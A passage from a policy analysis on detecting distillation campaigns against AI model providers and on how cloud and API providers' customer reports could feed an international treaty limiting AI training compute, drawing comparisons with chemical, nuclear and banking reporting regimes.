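With verified names, Anthropic could still have connected accounts with the same owner before their requests revealed a pattern, traced payments to a common source, and asked an identified company what it was doing. A national authority could ask the same company for an explanation.

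The provider would still be uncertain of the company's purpose, because a software firm testing its own product or a university comparing models may also send thousands of similar prompts. Once the customer has the answers, it can train a model on them, delete them or pass them to someone else, and the provider will not see which.

A company's name also does not show whether its government gave the orders, which would matter to a treaty body because treaties bind states. The US agencies allege only that the Chinese government was probably aware. CNAS suggests that the three campaigns in February may have been coordinated because they used similar methods, but the companies could also have bought access from similar resellers.

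Identity checks can also give the wrong name:

- A customer may present false documents, or real documents that belong to somebody else.
- A front company may be properly registered and pass every check while working for a hidden client.
- A reseller may give its own name and refuse to disclose its customers.
- A thief may use the account of an honest customer who has already passed the checks.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for its OpenAI models, according to CNAS. The defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. More thorough checks on the account holders would not have identified them, because the accounts belonged to the customers whose credentials had been stolen.

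Even imperfect identity checks can make a distillation campaign more expensive. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. If opening an account takes only an email address and a payment card, a reseller can replace banned accounts cheaply. Replacing them would be slower if each new account needed a different verified owner.

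### Defences that do not depend on names

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new technical defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company now restricts the movement of Claude's reasoning between accounts, uses software to block attempts to extract that reasoning, and imposes bans and usage caps on persistent offenders.

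OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the attackers succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Both companies were measuring their own defences, and the figures concern hidden reasoning, the steps a model works through before it answers. Providers can withhold those steps, but paying customers still receive the answers, which a distiller can also train on.

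Another OpenAI experiment suggests that a model's answers are useful for distillation even without its exact reasoning. The company trained one copy of a model on another model's exact reasoning and a second copy on what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first, but after further training it led only when both could use the largest amount of computing tested, OKDIARIO reports. Hiding the reasoning seems to remove only part of the benefit. Identity checks could add more where the distiller collects ordinary answers, because the provider has to decide who may receive them.

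### False alarms

Few customers are distillers, so even a good detector will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose 100 of a provider's one million accounts belong to a distillation campaign. A detector that flags 90 percent of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 90 campaign accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones.

| | Campaign accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
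| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Missed or correctly ignored | 10 | 989,901 |

The provider now has 10,089 flagged accounts, and fewer than one in 100 belongs to the campaign. The proportion would be much higher for a campaign as large as the one in February. If 24,000 of the million accounts belonged to distillers, the same detector would flag 21,600 of them and 9,760 other accounts.

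Many of the innocent accounts would belong to businesses. The US agencies treat round-the-clock use with no idle periods as a warning sign, but an automated customer service system also runs all night. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) says more generally that legitimate high-volume business use can look like distillation.

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent for its new system. If that means 0.1 percent of innocent accounts, the system would raise about 1,000 false alarms in the example, and one flagged account in 12 would belong to the campaign. If it means 0.1 percent of harmless requests, and the errors are independent, a customer who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

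With verified identities, the provider can also check whether a flagged account shares an owner with other flagged accounts. If 80 percent of the campaign's flagged accounts do, but only 1 percent of the innocent ones do, the provider is left with 72 campaign accounts and about 100 false alarms, so about 42 percent of the remaining accounts belong to the campaign.

That result depends on the assumptions:

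| Test | Campaign accounts left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Shared owner, found for 80% of campaign accounts and 1% of others | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Same, but 5% of innocent accounts also share an owner | 72 | 500 | 13% |
| Distillers hide their owners, so the test finds only 10% of their accounts | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The 5 percent case may be realistic, because a large business can have many accounts and use all of them heavily. In the last case, if the provider dropped every account without a known link, it would lose 81 of the 90 campaign accounts it had already flagged. It should therefore examine accounts that share an owner first, but should not clear the others just because their owners look different.

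Linking accounts by verified owner can also recover some of the ten accounts that the detector missed. If one of them has the same owner as 20 flagged accounts, the provider can examine it too. This works only if the provider has already recorded who owns each account, including accounts with no suspicious activity. At the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of $39 per check, verifying all one million accounts would cost $39 million. Verifying only the 10,089 flagged accounts would cost about $393,000 but would miss this link.

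Knowing who a customer is also lets the provider handle doubtful cases more fairly. According to Help Net Security, the US agencies suggest that providers could switch suspected distillers to less capable models without telling them. A company flagged by mistake might then get worse answers for months without knowing why. A provider that knows the company's identity can first ask it to explain its usage.

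## What would a report have to contain to help a treaty body?

A treaty body would want a report to show who rented the chips, how many, where and for how long. Cloud providers already hold most of this information. The treaty body would also want to know whether the customer trained a model, which the provider can only infer, and what the model can do, which the provider normally cannot find out. A useful report would distinguish what the provider has on record, what it has inferred and what it does not know. It would also let the treaty body add up one customer's orders with several providers.

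### Three academic proposals

Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme, published in October 2023, would apply to customers above a computing threshold, set at first near the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number or similar identifier, the names of directors, board members and owners, and a general description of what the computing was for. It would set internal warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks.

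The provider would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, based on signs such as unexplained funding or strong links to a country of concern. That is too narrow for a treaty body, because a well-funded company from a friendly country might not match the profile and still train a model above an agreed limit.

Egan and Heim expected their threshold to catch only a handful of models at first. They also expected the computing used in training to double every six to twelve months. After three years at that pace, the largest training runs would use 8 to 64 times as much computing, so a threshold left at its 2023 level would now catch many more customers. This is partly why they wanted regular revisions. They also advised against a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, because cloud access, unlike an exported chip, can be withdrawn. The United States has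 since tightened access anyway, with the licence requirement of November 2026.

Heim, Fist and colleagues explained in more technical detail what providers can see in *Governing Through the Cloud* (March 2024), and proposed extending customer checks to American AI developers. To protect privacy, they suggested that a provider might report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They built their proposal around Biden's Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Their technical account is less dated because it is based on how providers bill customers and run data centres.

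*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025, revised that September) starts from an international limit on training. Providers would identify and log large users and report suspicious activity to oversight bodies, and chips might eventually report large-scale use automatically. The paper treats the American customer rules as a strong precedent, but that precedent looks weaker now that the 2024 proposal is dormant.

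Automatic reporting by chips is also some way off, whereas billing records already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that regulators cannot yet rely on, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs of training.

### What treaty drafts ask of providers

Most proposed AI agreements give cloud providers a small role. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that five include some reporting of computing use, but only two include customer checks by providers. One of the two is *Toward a Global Regime*, which Koopmanschap co-wrote.

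*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a detailed draft treaty, shows where customer records would fit. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A state would have to report any run above 10²² operations before it began, and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the operations. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Cloud companies, like any other owner, would declare their clusters to domestic authorities, and the state would send the treaty body an updated register every 90 days.

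The draft requires the register to list the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. These details don't identify the customers who rent the chips, but a provider's report could link a declared cluster to the company that used it. Scher and colleagues also recommend setting up oversight through cloud providers now, as one of several preparations for a treaty.

### What a cloud provider can see

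Heim and colleagues think it is very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify the chips and hours on a provider's bill. Names, addresses and IP addresses are easier to fake. The provider also knows which data centre it used, and measures power consumption and network traffic to keep the machines running. Some providers record how heavily each chip is used.

A provider can use these measurements to make a reasonable guess at whether a customer is training a model. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to use thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little internet traffic. A company serving a finished model to the public would normally have much more internet traffic.

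The guess can be wrong. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, with nobody trying to deceive the software. A customer could disguise a training run by changing its pattern of use, though this would probably slow the run. Even a 5 percent error rate would misclassify 10 of every 200 large customers, and Heim and colleagues warn that this rate may be too high when a mistake triggers a report to a regulator.

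A provider normally cannot inspect the customer's code, training data or finished model. Confidential computing might one day help by letting a customer prove a single fact, such as how much computing a run used, without showing the provider anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

### What a model provider can see

Heim and colleagues exclude access to ready-made models from their study, though they say the same powers could help governments that wanted to regulate it. A model provider is in almost the opposite position to a cloud provider. It runs the model itself, so its systems process the questions and answers, even where contracts or privacy law stop its staff from reading them. But it cannot see the computers on which a customer might train another model.

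| | Cloud provider | Model API provider |
|---|---|---|
| Already holds | Account details, chips, hours, data centre, power use, network traffic | Account details, model used, tokens, time of each request |
| Can infer | Total operations, and whether the customer is training or serving a model | Which accounts share an owner, and whether requests look like distillation |
| Cannot normally see | Code, training data, finished model | What the customer does with the answers, and how much computing it uses elsewhere |

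The provider's own systems record the volume and timing of use, so these are more reliable than the owner's name. A flagged pattern is the provider's interpretation, and an outsider would need examples to judge it.

### One customer, four providers

Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 10²⁶ operations, which was the reporting threshold in Biden's order and is ten times the limit in the earlier example. The company from state A again rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, this time H100s, which Scher and colleagues rate at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of capacity, the chips perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

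It then places the same order with three more providers. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the limit, but each provider records less than a third of the limit. Even if every chip had run at full capacity, no provider would have counted more than 7.7 × 10²⁵. A rule that required reports only above 10²⁶ would therefore produce no reports.

The four orders could serve a single training run. The company could use the providers one after another, copying the partly trained model from each to the next, or use them at the same time. *Toward a Global Regime* cites Google DeepMind research in which developers spread training across sites with about a hundredth of the network capacity previously needed and got similar results. But the company might instead have trained four separate models, each well within the limit.

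To notice the problem at all, the treaty body needs reports on smaller orders. A provider can easily calculate the most a customer could have done, so it makes sense to compare that maximum with the reporting threshold. The number of providers a company would then need to avoid every report is:

number of providers > treaty limit ÷ (reporting threshold × share of capacity in use)

| Reporting threshold | H100s that reach it in 90 days at full capacity | Providers needed to hide 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent |
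|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 3 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 26 |
| 10²⁴ | 130 | 251 |

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations looks like a fair compromise. That is about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, so it would leave out students and most small businesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise recommends first setting aside chips that could not support a large run and then checking the rest. Providers should count use over a rolling year, because a customer could otherwise stay below the threshold by renting fewer chips for longer.

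### Adding up without counting twice

Lowering the threshold gives the treaty body four reports, but the body still has to recognise that they concern one company. The company might sign one contract in its own name, two through subsidiaries and one through a reseller. Without a registration or tax number, which the 2024 proposal left out, officials would have to match names and addresses by hand.

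The customer tax number that Egan and Heim propose would help link orders, but each subsidiary has its own. Every report should therefore carry a common identifier for the customer's ultimate parent, such as its country of registration and company number, as well as one for the company that signed the contract. The treaty body could then add up all orders under the same parent. If a customer hid its parent behind a front company, the report would identify the wrong parent, and the treaty body would leave the order out of the real parent's total.

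Resellers cause the opposite error when an order is counted twice. Suppose another company places three of these orders, one of them through a reseller. Its true total is 9.2 × 10²⁵, just below the limit. If the reseller and its supplier both report the third order, the total appears to be 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the company wrongly appears to have broken the treaty. Including the same order number in both reports would prevent this.

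Providers could also look for shared customers themselves. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies learn which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Competition law may limit such exchanges, and the providers would still have to add up each shared customer's computing.

### A specimen report on rented computers

A report on the first order might look like this when the rental ends. The company and the numbers are invented.

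| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Example Models Ltd, state A, company no. 40117 | Checked against the company register |
| Ultimate parent | Example Holdings, state A, company no. 22960 | Customer's statement, checked against the register |
| Order | No. 881, direct sale, no reseller | Provider's records |
| Data centre | Site 3, state B | Provider's records |
| Chips | 10,000 H100s, linked as one cluster | Provider's records |
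| Period | 1 March to 29 May | Provider's records |
| Maximum operations | 7.7 × 10²⁵ with 16-bit numbers, 1.5 × 10²⁶ with 8-bit | Calculated from chips and hours |
| Estimated operations | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Measured use, assuming 16-bit numbers |
| Stated purpose | Training a language model | Customer's statement |
| Provider's assessment | Probably training | Steady use, little internet traffic |
| Large data transfers | To another provider's data centre on 29 May | Network records |

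The third column shows how far the treaty body should trust each entry. Without it, an official could easily give the customer's stated purpose the same weight as the number of chips.

The report gives two maximums because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the provider may not know which the customer used. The difference could determine whether a run is legal. Scher and colleagues' draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

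Including the chips and hours also lets the treaty body recalculate the total number of operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of capacity. At the speed given in the draft treaty, the same chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. If a report gave only the total, the treaty body could not find the reason for such a difference.

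The last line could be the most useful. A large transfer to another provider on the final day could mean the company was moving a partly trained model. It might also be an ordinary backup, but either way the treaty body would know which provider to ask next. The 2024 draft did not cover such transfers.

### A specimen report on a model API

For a model API, the provider would report on a group of accounts that it believes belong together.

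| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Example Models Ltd, state A, company no. 40117 | Verified for 45 of 60 accounts |
| Ultimate parent | Example Holdings, state A, company no. 22960 | Customer's statement, checked against the register |
| Linked accounts | 60 | 45 share a verified owner, 15 share a payment card with them |
| Sales channel | Direct, no reseller known | Provider's records |
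| Model | Name and version | Provider's records |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March | Provider's records |
| Volume | 5 billion tokens received | Provider's records |
| Timing | Continuous, with work moving to new accounts after each ban | Provider's records |
| Flagged pattern | Repeated requests for worked solutions to programming tasks | Provider's assessment |
| Customer's explanation | Testing its own software | Customer's statement |
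| Use of the answers | Unknown | None |

The company number is the same as in the first report, so the treaty body could see that the company renting 10,000 chips was also collecting another model's answers. That would be worth knowing even if each activity were legal.

The provider should leave the questions and answers out of the routine report. It could keep a few flagged requests for a later inquiry, in case the customer disputes the pattern.

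### Do the specimens pass the five tests?

| Test | Rented computers | Model API |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Yes, to a limit on training | Only partly, unless the treaty covers distillation |
| Accurate | Strong on chips and hours, weaker on ownership and purpose | Strong on volume and timing, weaker on ownership and purpose |
| Complete | Only if all providers use a low threshold and common identifiers | Also misses unauthorised resale and downloaded models |
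| Timely | Yes, if a first report goes out at signing | Usually after the customer has the answers |
| Lawful to share | Only with a legal route in the treaty and national law | The same |

Relevance is the main weakness of the API report. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each token and each parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. If the company used its 5 billion tokens once to train a model with 100 billion parameters, it would need:

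6 × 5 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10²¹ operations

That is less than a third of the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would require a state to report a run, and about 33,000 times below a limit of 10²⁶ operations. A bigger distillation campaign could exceed one of the draft's stricter limits. MiniMax allegedly exchanged up to 325 billion tokens with Claude. Training the same model on all of them would take about 2 × 10²³ operations, twice the draft's limit for further training of existing models. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ would need a separate rule on distillation before API reports could reveal a breach.

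A cloud provider can report much earlier than an API provider, because it knows about a large order before the work starts. It could report the customer's identity, the chips and the dates when the contract is signed, and the measured use when the work ends. An API provider usually has to wait for a suspicious pattern to appear, and by then the customer already has many of the model's answers.

### Checking a declaration

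The safest use of a report is to compare it with what a state has already declared. If state A declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations at this data centre between March and May, the provider's estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁵ supports the declaration, and the treaty body can spend its time elsewhere.

If A had declared only 10²⁵, the rest would need explaining, but the reason might be innocent. Egan and Heim note that developers run many experiments before and during the main run, so total use can be two to four times what the final training takes. A's total would be about three times, which is within that range. The treaty body should ask for a short account of the other work before it suspects A of lying.

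### Starting an inquiry

If A has declared nothing, the four cloud reports justify an inquiry. Together they show that one parent company has enough computing to exceed the limit, and they identify the sites to ask about. The treaty body could ask A whether the orders were for one run, and ask the providers for more detailed records of traffic between the sites.

The provider's assessment that the customer was probably training a model would be poor grounds for sanctions but a good reason to ask the customer what the orders were for. If the customer answered that it used two of them to serve a finished model to its users, the providers could check this against their records of internet traffic.

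### Proving a breach

The reports cannot prove a breach by themselves, even when the total exceeds the limit. If the company's 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations were two to four times what its final run needed, that run took between 3.1 × 10²⁵ and 6.2 × 10²⁵, which is legal. Whether the company's experiments also count towards the limit depends on how the treaty defines training. Scher and colleagues include large searches that adjust a model's parameters, so some of the experiments might count.

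For proof, inspectors would need evidence that the work formed one training run, such as the company's training logs, copies of the model saved during training, or a repeat of part of the computation. They would have to get this evidence from the company or the data centre. The provider's report could help them check that the logs cover all the hours the company rented.

A report can more easily clear a customer. If an order covered 5,000 H100s for 90 days, the customer could have performed at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations on them, even with 8-bit numbers and every chip at full capacity. The treaty body would know, without seeing the customer's code, that no run confined to those chips could have broken the limit. It would not know whether the customer had also used other chips.

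### Why silence does not show compliance

A state could break the treaty without any provider having anything to report, most simply by training on its own computers. Many leading AI companies also run their own data centres or have close financial ties to a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues warn that both sides then have unusually strong incentives to agree on a false report. They propose requiring companies to record their own internal use as if they were customers, but an outside body would still have to check those records.

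The treaty body also cannot be sure it knows about every data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. About 32,500 H100s running at 40 percent of capacity could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

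Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A state that divided 32,500 chips among five hidden buildings would have 6,500 in each, few enough that satellites might miss them.

If providers report only suspicious customers, as *Toward a Global Regime* proposes, the absence of a report may mean that there was no large customer, that the provider saw nothing odd about one, or that it never looked. Routine reports on every customer above the threshold would remove some of this doubt. Providers with no such customers could sign a statement saying so every three months. The treaty body could then tell a provider that reported having none from one that failed to report, and the national authority could punish false statements.

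Even then, a government that wanted to cheat would know which computers the system covered. Suppose the treaty body thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is hiding a forbidden run, and that reports would expose half of all such runs. If A chose its computers at random and no report arrived, the treaty body's estimate should fall to about 5 percent. If A chose computers that no provider reports on, the treaty body should expect no report whether or not A was cheating, so its estimate should stay at about 10 percent.

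## How could a company's report reach an international body, and would it be used?

A company's report would probably reach a treaty body through a government, because treaties bind states while companies answer to national law. Chemical and nuclear agreements already rely on governments to pass on what companies tell them. Banks' reports on suspicious customers go to national offices, which share some of the information with one another. A government can hold information back in all of these systems. Officials also seem to follow up only a small share of the reports they receive from banks.

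### From a chemical factory to an inspector

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have peaceful uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, for example, and chemists can also turn it into mustard gas. Companies therefore report such chemicals to a national authority, which declares them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

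The Convention's Verification Annex, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, requires a state to declare any site that uses more than 1 tonne of thiodiglycol a year, or more than 1 kilogram of BZ, an incapacitating agent on the same list. The OPCW may inspect a site at ten times these amounts, according to the UK government's *CWC annual past declaration* (2025). An ink factory that used 4 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year would be declared but not routinely inspected. One that used 12 tonnes would have its first inspection within a year of declaring, according to India's National Authority CWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the site's activities comply with the Convention, according to the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016).

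An AI treaty could use two levels in the same way. Providers would report customers above 10²⁵ operations, and inspectors could ask for access once a customer's total passed 10²⁶.

The OPCW visits only a fraction of the declared sites each year. India alone had 680 of them in 2023, according to its National Authority CWC. A blog post, *The verification regime applies to* (2024), lists 200 industry inspections a year planned worldwide for 2024 and 2025.

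Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, a state can mark its submissions confidential, and OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The Australian Government's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (1994), which reproduces the Convention, adds a secrecy clause. But the annex entitles other member states to receive the declarations so that they can judge compliance. If an AI treaty copied that rule, a provider's report on a customer could reach rival governments without a leak.

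Only some of the Convention's deadlines would suit AI. States declare the past year's activities by the end of March. The United Kingdom sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025*. On that timetable, a treaty body would hear about the specimen training run of 1 March to 29 May ten months after it ended. States must also declare planned activities before each year begins, and any later addition at least five days before it starts. That rule would have required a report by 24 February.

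Some states miss the deadlines. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) was still tracking declarations for 2024 a year after they were due, which suggests some were missing.

A state can also send a declaration on time and leave things out. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. For over a decade, the official source of information was its national authority, which worked for the government that had something to hide. After that government fell in December 2024, OPCW staff gained access to places and documents they had not seen before. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme and still need assessment, according to OPCW (2026). Staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025, and in January 2026 the new Syrian authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

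### Two governments describe one nuclear shipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Many states have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to report what it has sold to someone in another state, which resembles the case of a cloud provider with customers abroad.

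Suppose state B exports 40 tonnes of reactor-grade graphite to state A:

1. B tells the IAEA what it exported, how much, when, and where A intends to use it. It reports every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end.
2. The IAEA can ask A to confirm the shipment, and A has 60 days to answer. The version in Latvijas Vēstnesis, Latvia's official gazette, makes clear that the importer confirms what another state has reported.
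3. If the two accounts differ, the IAEA must let A explain before it draws any conclusion. It normally does so before requesting access.
4. Inspectors can then visit the location with at least 24 hours' notice and examine shipping records. If A cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way.

The protocol tells the IAEA not to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors concentrate on selected sites and on discrepancies.

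Treaty writers could adapt this to cloud computing by treating a large rental to a foreign customer as an export. B would report the customer, the chips and the dates, and A would be asked to confirm the order. If A denied it, the treaty body would have a specific contradiction to investigate. A's confirmation would be weaker evidence than it is for graphite, because customs officers can see a shipment arrive but can't see a company log in to a data centre abroad.

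The protocol also adds small orders together. Graphite exports become reportable once they exceed 30 tonnes to one country in any 12 months, so an exporter cannot avoid reporting by sending 10 tonnes at a time. A limit on training would need a total for each company rather than each country.

The timetable is again too slow. A report on the specimen run would be due on 30 May, the day after the run ended, and A could take until 29 July to confirm it.

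The exporting government has some discretion too. For graphite, it decides whether the shipment is for use in a reactor and therefore reportable. An equivalent clause for computing would let B's government decide whether a customer was training a model, and it might favor a good customer by deciding that it was not.

### Banks report to national offices

Banks send suspicious activity reports to their country's financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is FinCEN. The units belong to the Egmont Group, an international network that gives them a secure channel for exchanging information, but no international office collects the reports.

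The United States seems to share very little of its material abroad. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, answered 1,115 requests from foreign financial intelligence units, and sent 359 unsolicited disclosures abroad. One disclosure may draw on many bank reports, so these figures do not give the exact share of reports passed on. Most of this sharing answered requests, so a foreign unit will mostly learn about matters it already knows to ask about.

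Other countries have similar problems. The Egmont Group's *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026) finds that less effective national systems are often slow to reply and make few spontaneous disclosures.

Financial intelligence units can act quickly when both governments want the same result. Through its Rapid Response Program, FinCEN alerts foreign units to money that fraudsters have stolen from American victims. Victims reported over $362.6 million in losses in fiscal 2025, and foreign partners froze about half of it. Neither government has a reason to protect the thieves in these cases, but a government might protect an AI company it favours, so a treaty body investigating that company could expect less help.

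| | Chemicals | Nuclear exports | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reporter | Chemical company | Exporting company | Bank |
| Who passes the information abroad | National authority | Exporting state | Financial intelligence unit |
| What the international body receives | Declarations of all sites above the threshold | All exports on an agreed list | No reports |
| Main check | Inspection | Importer's confirmation, then access | Police inquiry |
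| Time to the first official report | Up to 15 months for past activity, 5 days' warning for new plans | Up to 5 months | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect |

### How many bank reports does anyone use?

Nobody knows exactly what American police do with the reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that agencies largely do not record this. Congress had ordered the Justice Department to give the Treasury annual statistics on how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted supplied the statistics.

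The available figures measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Europol, for 2014 | Suspicious transaction reports that European police investigated | About 10% |
| Bank survey, for 2017 | Suspicious activity reports that led US law enforcement to contact the bank again | Median of 4% |
| GAO, for 2014 to 2023 | Reports of large cash transactions that police opened in FinCEN's portal | 5.4% |
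| FinCEN, for 2025 | US tax crime investigations that began with a bank filing | 11.7% |
| FinCEN, for 2025 | US tax crime investigations whose main suspect had at least one bank filing | 88.6% |

The Europol figure comes from a study of almost a million reports. Rob Wainwright, then the agency's director, was most surprised by how constant the 10 percent was, according to BusinessLive's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017). The figure is still the clearest estimate of how many suspicion reports the police pursue, but it is more than a decade old.

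The survey figure is from *Getting to Effectiveness* by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wants lighter rules. It covers only banks that track police inquiries, and it probably understates use, because an officer can read a report without contacting the bank. The same banks reviewed about 16 million computer alerts in 2017 to produce 640,000 reports, about one for every 25 alerts.

Banks must file a cash report for any cash transaction above $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks suspicious. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted about 167 million of these reports over ten years. The 5.4 percent figure leaves out agencies that download the data to their own systems, but use is low even when they are included. In 2023, police using either method opened fewer than 3 percent of the reports filed over the decade.

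FinCEN's two percentages are shares of investigations, not of reports. FinCEN gives the 11.7 percent figure for all bank filings, though the Cato Institute (2026), a critic of the rules, attributes all of it to suspicious activity reports. Those reports started 89.3 percent of the cases that came from bank filings, or about 10.4 percent of the tax investigators' new cases.

### Why banks report too much

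A bank that is unsure whether to file a report will file it, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time but failing to file a necessary one may bring a large penalty. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties across three cases in fiscal 2025, including one against TD Bank.

Some banks file suspicious activity reports (SARs) mainly to protect themselves from penalties, which is called defensive reporting. The law firm Adams & Reese's *SAR quality over quantity* describes many filings that rested largely on cash activity, or on conduct that was unusual but lawful, with no analysis connecting it to a crime. Banks also hear little about which reports helped. The US Government Accountability Office found that FinCEN, the agency that collects the reports, could not give banks comprehensive feedback because the police did not tell it which reports had been useful.

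The number of reports can jump when legal risk rises, even if the reporting duty stays the same. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in suspicious activity reporting warrants another look* extended the pre-2001 trend and projected about 600,000 bank reports in 2014, but banks filed 927,000. The comparison covers only banks, which already had to report, so the increase does not come from the new kinds of business that the 2001 Patriot Act brought into the system. Some of it could still reflect better detection software or more crime rather than defensive reporting.

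Reports of unusual transactions in the Netherlands kept rising, from 2.3 million in 2023 to almost 3.5 million in 2024, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025).

The 2024 cloud proposal would have given providers the same incentive. The Commerce Department assumed that an AI training report would take 20 minutes, which would cost $39 at the rate it used for account checks. The maximum civil penalty on the $43 million order in the earlier example was about $86 million. A provider that compared only these two amounts would report if it saw a 1 in 2 million chance of receiving the maximum penalty for not reporting. If the report took 100 hours, the provider would still report if it saw a chance of about 1 in 7,000.

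A fixed threshold in chip-hours would remove much of the guesswork, but it could become outdated, as the threshold for cash reports has. The US Treasury set that threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent each year since 2014. Training runs grow much faster than prices, which strengthens Egan and Heim's case for revising an AI threshold regularly.

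The number of reports would be manageable, at least at first. About 320 H100s running at full capacity can perform 10²⁵ operations in a year. If all 20.2 million advanced chips in Epoch AI's count performed like an H100, and their owners rented them all out in lots of 320, there would be about 63,000 reportable customers worldwide. Even this extreme upper limit is only about 1 percent of the number of suspicious activity reports that FinCEN receives each year.

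### What defenders of the bank reports answer

Supporters reply that critics count the wrong thing, because a report may sit unread for years and then help an officer who is investigating the customer for something else. FinCEN says 464 agencies can search its database directly, and users ran more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. The FBI linked bank reports to subjects in 38.8 percent of its active investigations of complex financial crime, and to 2,795 people convicted that year.

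Guy Ficco, head of criminal investigation at the Internal Revenue Service, calls data from bank filings "often the first signal that something isn't right", according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*.

The searches show that investigators value the database. Two-thirds of the tax investigators' main suspects had a cash report to their name, but this does not show that the reports helped. Banks file more than 21 million cash reports a year, and someone under investigation for a large tax fraud has probably handled a lot of cash.

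User surveys are inconclusive about how useful FinCEN's data is. In FinCEN's latest survey, 91 percent of respondents who search the data found it valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit how useful the results are. In earlier years only 2 to 10 percent of users replied, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). GAO also recommended that the Justice Department produce government-wide figures on the outcomes of investigations. The office that was building the database for those figures closed in July 2025, and the recommendation was still open in 2026.

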